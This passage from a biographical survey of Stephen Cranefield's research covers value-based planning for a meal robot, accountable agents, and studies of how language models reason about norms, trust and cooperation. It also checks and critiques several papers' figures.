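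Their example is a robot that provides meals for an elderly person. It can make toast, heat a frozen meal, or get pizza from either a local shop or a cheaper but less sustainable multinational, which they call "evil". The robot considers four values: the user's desire, health, wealth and sustainability. Each has a target level and a current level, which falls over time if nothing supports the value. The programmer labels actions with their effects on these values. For example, eating pizza lowers health by 5 points and eating the frozen meal raises it by 10.

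The robot looks for the plan with the lowest total of:

salience × (max{target − level, 0})²

Salience is the weight of a value in the situation, and the level is what the plan would produce. Because the shortfall is squared, large shortfalls count disproportionately. If the target is 100, raising a value from 20 to 30 improves the score by 1,500, while raising one from 80 to 90 improves it by only 300. Raising a value above the target does not improve the score further.

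The robot has to score whole courses of action, since choosing pizza at the first step commits it to the health effects of eating pizza later. Cranefield and colleagues translated the tree of goals and plans into constraints and gave these to a standard solver, which took about a quarter of a second. They handled uncertainty by averaging over the possible outcomes. For example, someone getting pizza from the local shop walks in good weather, gaining 4 points of health, but drives in bad weather. If each kind of weather is equally likely, the expected gain from walking is 2 points, which brings the expected health effect of the local pizza to −3.

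In their main example every target is 100 and all four values have equal salience. The starting levels are 110 for desire, 50 for health, 80 for wealth and 20 for sustainability. The paper reports that local pizza is the best choice, but its formula gives a different answer:

| Meal | Desire | Health | Wealth | Sustainability | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen meal | +10 | +10 | −7 | +15 | 6,554 |
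| Toast | +5 | −10 | −1 | +20 | 7,641 |
| Local pizza | +20 | −3 | −20 | +8.5 | 9,521 |
| "Evil" pizza | +20 | −5 | −10 | −5 | 11,150 |

Changing the salience of the values would not put local pizza ahead of the frozen meal. The frozen meal is better for health, wealth and sustainability, and the pizza's only advantage is in desire, which is already above its target. The formula or the starting levels may contain a misprint, or the software may have calculated something else.

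The paper gives three other outcomes. The frozen meal wins if all four values are equally important, and toast wins if wealth overrides everything else. If wealth matters somewhat more than the other values and sustainability doesn't matter at all, the multinational's pizza wins, and the paper's explanation is its price. That pizza is cheaper than the local one, but the frozen meal is cheaper than both. The multinational's pizza could beat the frozen meal only if the user's desire counted for much more than health.

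### Can a robot add up values?

These discrepancies are in the example and don't refute the general method. A more basic question is whether values can be listed, measured and traded off as the method requires. Cranefield and colleagues relied for their list on psychological research, including work by Schwartz, which suggests that people share a set of basic values and differ mainly in their priorities. That research supports broad headings such as self-enhancement, but a robot needs more specific values, which its designer has to choose. For instance, the four values in the example don't include the pleasure of eating with someone.

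Cranefield and colleagues also acknowledged that values are hard to measure directly and that money, for example, only approximates wealth. The points in the example are guesses, but its ranking doesn't depend on getting them exactly right. The frozen meal's effect on health would have to fall from +10 to about −2 before toast ranked higher. Putting all the values on one scale is harder to justify, because the designer has to say how much health is worth a given amount of money.

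Because the scores are added up, a large enough gain in one value can make up for a loss in another. This is reasonable when the choice is between a cheaper meal and a more sustainable one, but not if the user is allergic to an ingredient. A programmer could exclude the dangerous meal with a condition on the plan, but that would be a fixed rule outside the value calculation. The model also requires that conflicting values are never both important, which rules out many of the dilemmas in which a carer would most want help.

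Another difficulty is that the formula treats the user's desire as only one of four concerns, although the robot's main value is to support its user. If the user's recent wishes have all been met, the formula gives no weight to their wish for pizza tonight. Many people would say that a competent adult's decision about dinner should be final, though a doctor might approve of the formula's approach. Cranefield and colleagues did not test the system with users. They presented the use of values to explain the robot's behaviour as one of the approach's main advantages, but left it for later work.

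In 2019, Cranefield and Frank Dignum used social practices to guide an agent's everyday interactions. A social practice is a familiar pattern of activity, such as a shared meal, in which everyone has a rough idea of who does what. People don't follow a fixed script, but an agent would take too long to plan for every possible response. In their system, a BDI agent keeps track of the landmarks a practice normally passes through and uses its existing plans to carry out the actions others expect of it.

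### Answering for a decision

At an Otago seminar, *Making agents social* (2018), Cranefield listed accountability, human values and social commitments as topics of his recent and emerging research. He then wrote "Accountability for Practical Reasoning Agents" (2019) with Oren and Wamberto Vasconcelos, drawing on fields such as healthcare and management to set out requirements for accountable software. Cranefield and Oren developed the subject further in *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026).

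Cranefield and Oren ask what a software agent would need to take part in accountability, by answering for its own actions and demanding answers from others. Much research on accountable AI instead treats software as something for people to track and control.

In the accounts they draw on, an agent answers to those with a legitimate claim on its work, usually because they gave it a task or the power to make certain decisions. They may ask it to justify its actions and penalise it if the justification is inadequate. The agent answers for matters within the power they gave it, including its results and whether it followed the relevant norms. The meal robot might answer to its user for the choice of dinner and to a clinic for keeping to a prescribed diet, but not for the price of pizza.

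The process has three stages. First, the agent reports what it did. The other party then questions it and the agent defends itself. Finally, the other party reaches a judgement. This may lead to a penalty, but the agent might instead have to correct the mistake, compensate someone or change its procedures. In a system of software agents, the other party could also send it a better plan.

To take part, the agent has to decide in advance what information to keep, and the other party has to decide when to ask for an account. An expectation monitor could help with the timing by reporting that something is overdue. But a report of a violation doesn't show whether the agent was careless or faced circumstances beyond its control, so the agent needs a chance to explain. Cranefield and Oren add that these exchanges can help to spread norms. A newcomer would learn more from hearing why someone's excuse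 failed than from seeing one visitor shout at another.

Accountability also has drawbacks. Cranefield and Oren cite the political scientists March and Olsen, who found that people who expect to answer for their decisions become wary of change and take fewer risks. Cranefield and Oren attribute this to human psychology and argue that rational agents designed to reason about accountability should not have the same problem. This seems doubtful, since they also expect a rational agent to work harder on goals it must answer for, to avoid penalties. For the same reason, it might reject an unusual plan that works better on average, because a failure would be harder to defend.

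## Language-model agents and his stated views on AI

Cranefield's earlier systems needed someone to write social knowledge, such as a delivery rule, a grammar of possible norms or a health score for pizza, in a formal notation. Since 2024 he and his colleagues have studied whether large language models can supply some of this knowledge instead. A language model is trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next, and it can answer questions about a situation described in everyday language. Tony Savarimuthu co-wrote all the papers on norms, trust and cooperation. Surangika Ranathunga, who had earlier connected the expectation monitor to Jason and is now at Massey University, co-wrote three of them.

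### A proposal from 2024

In *Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs* (2024), Savarimuthu, Ranathunga and Cranefield argued that researchers should build normative agents around language models. Designers of logic-based agents often supply the norms in advance, which is unrealistic in an open system where norms change. Formal notations also capture the nuances of real norms poorly, and reasoning that works in one setting tends to fail outside it. People discuss norms in ordinary language, and an agent with a language model could do the same, asking which norms apply to its situation, what the penalty is for breaking them and how to comply.

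A general-purpose model has learned many common norms from its training text, but perhaps not the customs of a particular workplace or culture. Savarimuthu and colleagues suggested teaching it these by fine-tuning, or further training on examples that people have labelled. Fine-tuning produces a fixed set of norms, so they also wanted the agent to keep learning, for example by detecting that someone has been told off, and to store new norms in a memory outside the model. Earlier simulations had represented a sanction as a ready-made signal, whereas a language model might also explain why someone was angry.

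Their example is a robot looking after a child under three, who asks for a large pair of scissors to cut paper. The robot knows some general norms but not every case they cover. It queries the model about whether fetching the scissors would break any norms, and the model identifies two. The robot then requests an alternative that still lets the child cut paper, and the model suggests safety scissors, if his mother agrees. The robot stores what it has learned so that it can respond without the model next time. This would save time and money, but a stored norm could become outdated once the child is old enough for ordinary scissors.

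The paper lists five difficulties. An agent has to turn the language model's sentences into actions and its own beliefs into text, which requires changes to designs such as the BDI architecture. Models invent facts, and in 2024 many researchers considered them far behind people at reasoning. Training a model cost too much for most researchers, and even using a commercial one was expensive. Examples labelled by experts are also expensive, and examples from particular cultures are even harder to get. There were also ethical concerns about privacy, bias and transparency, and some researchers objected to using AI for moral reasoning at all. Savarimuthu and colleagues expected rapid progress on most of the problems with the models themselves, and urged specialists in multi-agent systems to work on combining models with agents.

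They also suggested that a model could oversee a society of agents. It might detect whether a norm was spreading or dying out, point out where norms conflicted, and propose better ones. An overseer would first need to recognise when someone had broken a norm.

### Rules of the house

*Norm Violation Detection in Multi-Agent Systems using Large Language Models* (He, Ranathunga and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models could detect norm violations in 80 computer-generated stories about a couple and their two young children. Each story is a list of 6 to 30 events, such as a person entering a room or moving a tomato to a crate, with distractions such as a cat meowing. The researchers wrote five prohibitions and five obligations for the household. For instance, nobody should enter an occupied bathroom, and fruit and vegetables other than bananas belong in the refrigerator. Three people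 judged each story, and the majority view counted as correct.

| Model | All norms | Prohibitions | Obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 58% | 69% | 48% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 81% | 87% | 74% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 86% | 90% | 83% |

The overall scores overstate how well the models detected violations. ChatGPT-4 missed 51% of the violations that people had identified, and wrongly reported a violation in only 4% of the other cases. Together with its overall accuracy, these rates imply that about a fifth of the cases were violations. A program that always answered "no violation" would therefore have scored about 80%, about the same as Mixtral and far above Llama 2. Some of ChatGPT-4's misses may have been due to caution, because it often answered that the matter could not be determined, which the researchers counted as "no". Cranefield and colleagues warned that an agent relying on even the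 best of the three models might still break norms and face sanctions, though much stronger models have appeared since.

He and colleagues suggested that the models did better on prohibitions because people state prohibitions more often than obligations, so the training text contains more of them. Missing actions may also be harder to spot, as with tipping in Savarimuthu's restaurant simulation. In one of the household stories, the phone rings twice and nobody answers, although a norm requires the nearest person to pick it up.

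The results also depended on the wording of the prompt. The researchers had to tell the models who the parents were, that everyone started in the living room and that events missing from the story had not happened. They did not give the models a floor plan, and Llama 2 sometimes wrongly inferred that rooms such as the kitchen had crawl spaces. A comparison with a logic-based monitor, which should handle lists of simple events well, would have been useful, but they left this for later.

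Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026) ran a different test in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, asking five newer models eight questions about each of 30 short written stories and 30 comic strips. The models averaged 95% on the written stories and 84% on the comic strips, and GPT-4o did best on both. They had the most trouble with stories in which someone punishes bystanders for letting an offence pass.

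### Splitting the bill

This kind of second-order punishment is part of a well-known mathematical model by Boyd and Richerson, published in 1992, in which punishment sustains cooperation in a group. Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, with Cranefield among the co-authors, recreated it with eight agents that used Llama 3 70B. The agents eat in two groups of four and split each bill. Each agent would prefer the premium meal to the budget one, and if it orders premium, the other three pay most of the extra cost. The prompt gives each agent one of four strategies:

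- An easy-going cooperator orders the budget meal and never punishes anyone.
- A cooperator-punisher orders the budget meal and punishes anyone who orders premium.
- A moralist does the same, but also punishes agents that fail to punish.
- A reluctant cooperator orders premium until someone punishes it, and budget from then on.

Punishing costs the punisher something and normally costs the punished agent more. After each meal, an agent compares its payoff with that of another agent chosen at random, and adopts the other's strategy with probability:

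1 / (1 + e^−(other's payoff − own payoff))

The probability of switching is 50% if the payoffs are equal and 88% if the other agent is ahead by two points. The researchers ran six simulations of ten rounds each, one for every combination of starting group and penalty.

| Starting group | Model sets the costs | Punished agent loses 3, punisher loses 1 | Punished agent loses 6, punisher loses 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
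| 3 moralists, 2 punishers, 2 reluctant, 1 easy-going | Reluctant cooperators take over | Moralists and punishers remain | Moralists take over |
| 2 moralists, 2 punishers, 3 reluctant, 1 easy-going | Reluctant cooperators dominate | Moralists take over | Moralists and punishers remain |

Explicit penalties eliminated the reluctant cooperators in all four runs that used them, as Boyd and Richerson's work would predict. When the researchers let the model decide the costs, it apparently set the penalties too low to deter anyone. Whether moralists or punishers prevail may be mostly luck, because once nobody orders premium, neither group has anyone to punish, so they earn the same and each comparison is equally likely to favor either. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues said the findings were preliminary and needed more systematic testing.

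The language model's role was also limited. The researchers chose the strategies, the agents followed them without a mistake, and a formula determined when they switched. The experiment therefore shows that a model can follow a strategy described in words, but it is weaker evidence of how cooperative models would be without assigned strategies. That seems to vary by model. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), each new generation of agents learned from the strategies of the most successful half of the previous one. Cooperation grew reliably among agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not among those using Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o. The option of costly punishment also affected the three models differently.

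### Does a model understand trust?

In *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?* (2025), Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues studied pairs rather than groups. They used a theory by Castelfranchi and Falcone, in which one person trusts another when the first believes the second is able and willing to do something that serves the first's goal. They wrote five conversations between a professor and a prospective PhD student called Alex. After each one, a language model answered questions about what the two wanted, how far they trusted each other and how they could improve that trust.

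In the fourth conversation, Alex has missed a second deadline without asking for help. The professor sets an easier task and asks for weekly updates. GPT-4o answered that the relationship was strained but that both sides wanted to repair it, and recommended steady progress and open communication.

For two of the conversations, the researchers scored GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and Gemma 2 9B from 0 to 3 by how closely their answers matched the first author's. GPT-4o did best overall, but scored only 1 for judging how secure the two people felt in the fourth conversation. It also reported that the professor had asked for a clear methodology when he had not, a small error that might waste a student's time. Debnath and colleagues concluded that people should treat the models as sources of advice rather than of "absolute truth".

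The models also played the professor or the student and planned how to win the other's trust. As a professor recruiting a student, GPT-4o suggested a warm reply, copies of recent papers, a video call and an introduction to current students. These ideas are sensible, but no student responded to them, so the experiment can't show that they would work. Because the prompt explained the theory and its criteria of willingness, competence and safety, the study mainly tested whether a model could apply a theory it had been given.

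Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models*, looked inside a model for its own representation of trust. They used GPT-J-6B, an older model that lets researchers record its internal activity. First, GPT-4o wrote one-line stories about two software engineers, Katherine and Alice. In 100 of them Katherine trusts Alice, and in another 100 she does not. GPT-J represents each word, or part of a word, as 4,096 numbers in each of its 28 layers. The researchers averaged these numbers for each set of stories, subtracted one average from the other and then averaged across the layers. The result is a vector, which they took as the model's representation of trust. They repeated this for other concepts, such as competence and honesty, and compared the vectors by cosine similarity:

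cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

A value of 1 means two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are unrelated and −1 that they are opposite. The researchers set the threshold for a strong match at 0.6 after measuring the similarities among 60 general concepts, mostly emotions and attitudes, and finding that only the top fifth of pairs exceeded that value. They then listed the concepts that each of five theories associates with trust.

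| Theory | Average similarity to trust | Concepts above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Castelfranchi | 0.73 | 8 of 10 |
| Marsh | 0.70 | 7 of 9 |
| McAllister | 0.67 | 4 of 5 |
| McKnight | 0.66 | 5 of 6 |
| Mayer | 0.45 | 5 of 9 |

Debnath and colleagues concluded that GPT-J's representation was closest to Castelfranchi's theory, but that result depends on the concepts they chose. In their 2025 paper, they describe the theory as treating trust as a positive expectation, yet their 2026 list of its concepts leaves out "expectation", which has a similarity of only 0.22. Adding it would lower the theory's average to 0.68 and put Marsh's theory first. Counting the concepts above the threshold favours theories with longer lists. McKnight's theory has the highest proportion of concepts above the threshold, by a small margin.

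Mayer's theory scored lowest largely because of "risk", at −0.85, although in that theory trusting someone means being willing to take a risk. "Cooperation" reached 0.90, but "benevolence" scored −0.14, which is strange because the benevolence stories were about Alice kindly helping Katherine. Some of the scores may reflect the wording of the stories more than the concepts.

Other research also found a weak match for benevolence. *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025) compared models with people on decisions such as how much money to lend someone. Competence and integrity generally led to more favourable decisions from both, but the models were least like people in their response to benevolence. The models also differed from one another, so GPT-J may not be typical. Debnath and colleagues planned to examine more models. They also suggested adding trust-related vectors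 to a model's internal activity to make its replies more trustworthy, but had not yet tried this.

### Finding things on the web

In his single-author paper *Are LLMs and the Model Context Protocol Sufficient for Automating Web-based Information Processing?*, Cranefield (2025) asked whether language models now make possible the personal assistants that supporters of the Semantic Web had imagined. These assistants would find information across the web and reason about it, and his earlier projects on desktop tools and separate databases had similar aims. The Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting models to other software. A program called a server gives the model a list of tools and resources, and the model can then request information from the server or have it run a tool (Willison, 2024).

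Cranefield tried to use a language model to automate a multi-step task of searching the web and filtering the results. This worked only after he gave the model detailed instructions for using the relevant sites. Having to write such instructions removes much of the convenience, since the user must already know where to look and how. He proposed giving models a way to discover suitable sites and adding instructions for models to web pages. He also wanted sites to be described by the tasks they serve. For example, a library might describe its catalogue as a way to find out which branch has a book, so that the model does not have to work this out from a search form.

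Websites can now do part of this with WebMCP, a browser feature described in Cloudflare's *WebMCP* documentation from August 2026. A site can offer tools that agents discover and use directly, instead of repeatedly taking screenshots and deciding where to click. The agent still has to find the right site first.

The University of Otago lists a 2023 paper on the need for rules for agents that can act on the web, "Governing Agents on the Web", which Cranefield wrote with Charpenay, Baldoni, Ciortea, Padget and Singh for a workshop's "blue sky" ideas category. In a 2021 journal article, he and Jeremy Pitt proposed a conceptual model and a "metaplatform" for designing public interest technology, technology intended to serve the public.

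### Teaching and public role

Cranefield teaches "When Machines Decide" at Otago, along with courses on information systems and data management. The university's media database, in its entry *Professor Stephen Cranefield*, lists him for journalists as an expert on artificial intelligence, autonomous systems and social computing. In October 2025 he joined a panel in Bologna called "Agents, LLMs, and the Web: A Brave New World?", according to the *Preface* to the proceedings of the HyperAgents 2025 workshop, which also include his paper on the Model Context Protocol.

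Cranefield's published views on language models appear mostly in joint papers and concern whether agents can rely on these models for social reasoning. The papers on norms, trust and cooperation do not discuss catastrophic risk from AI or a pause in AI development.
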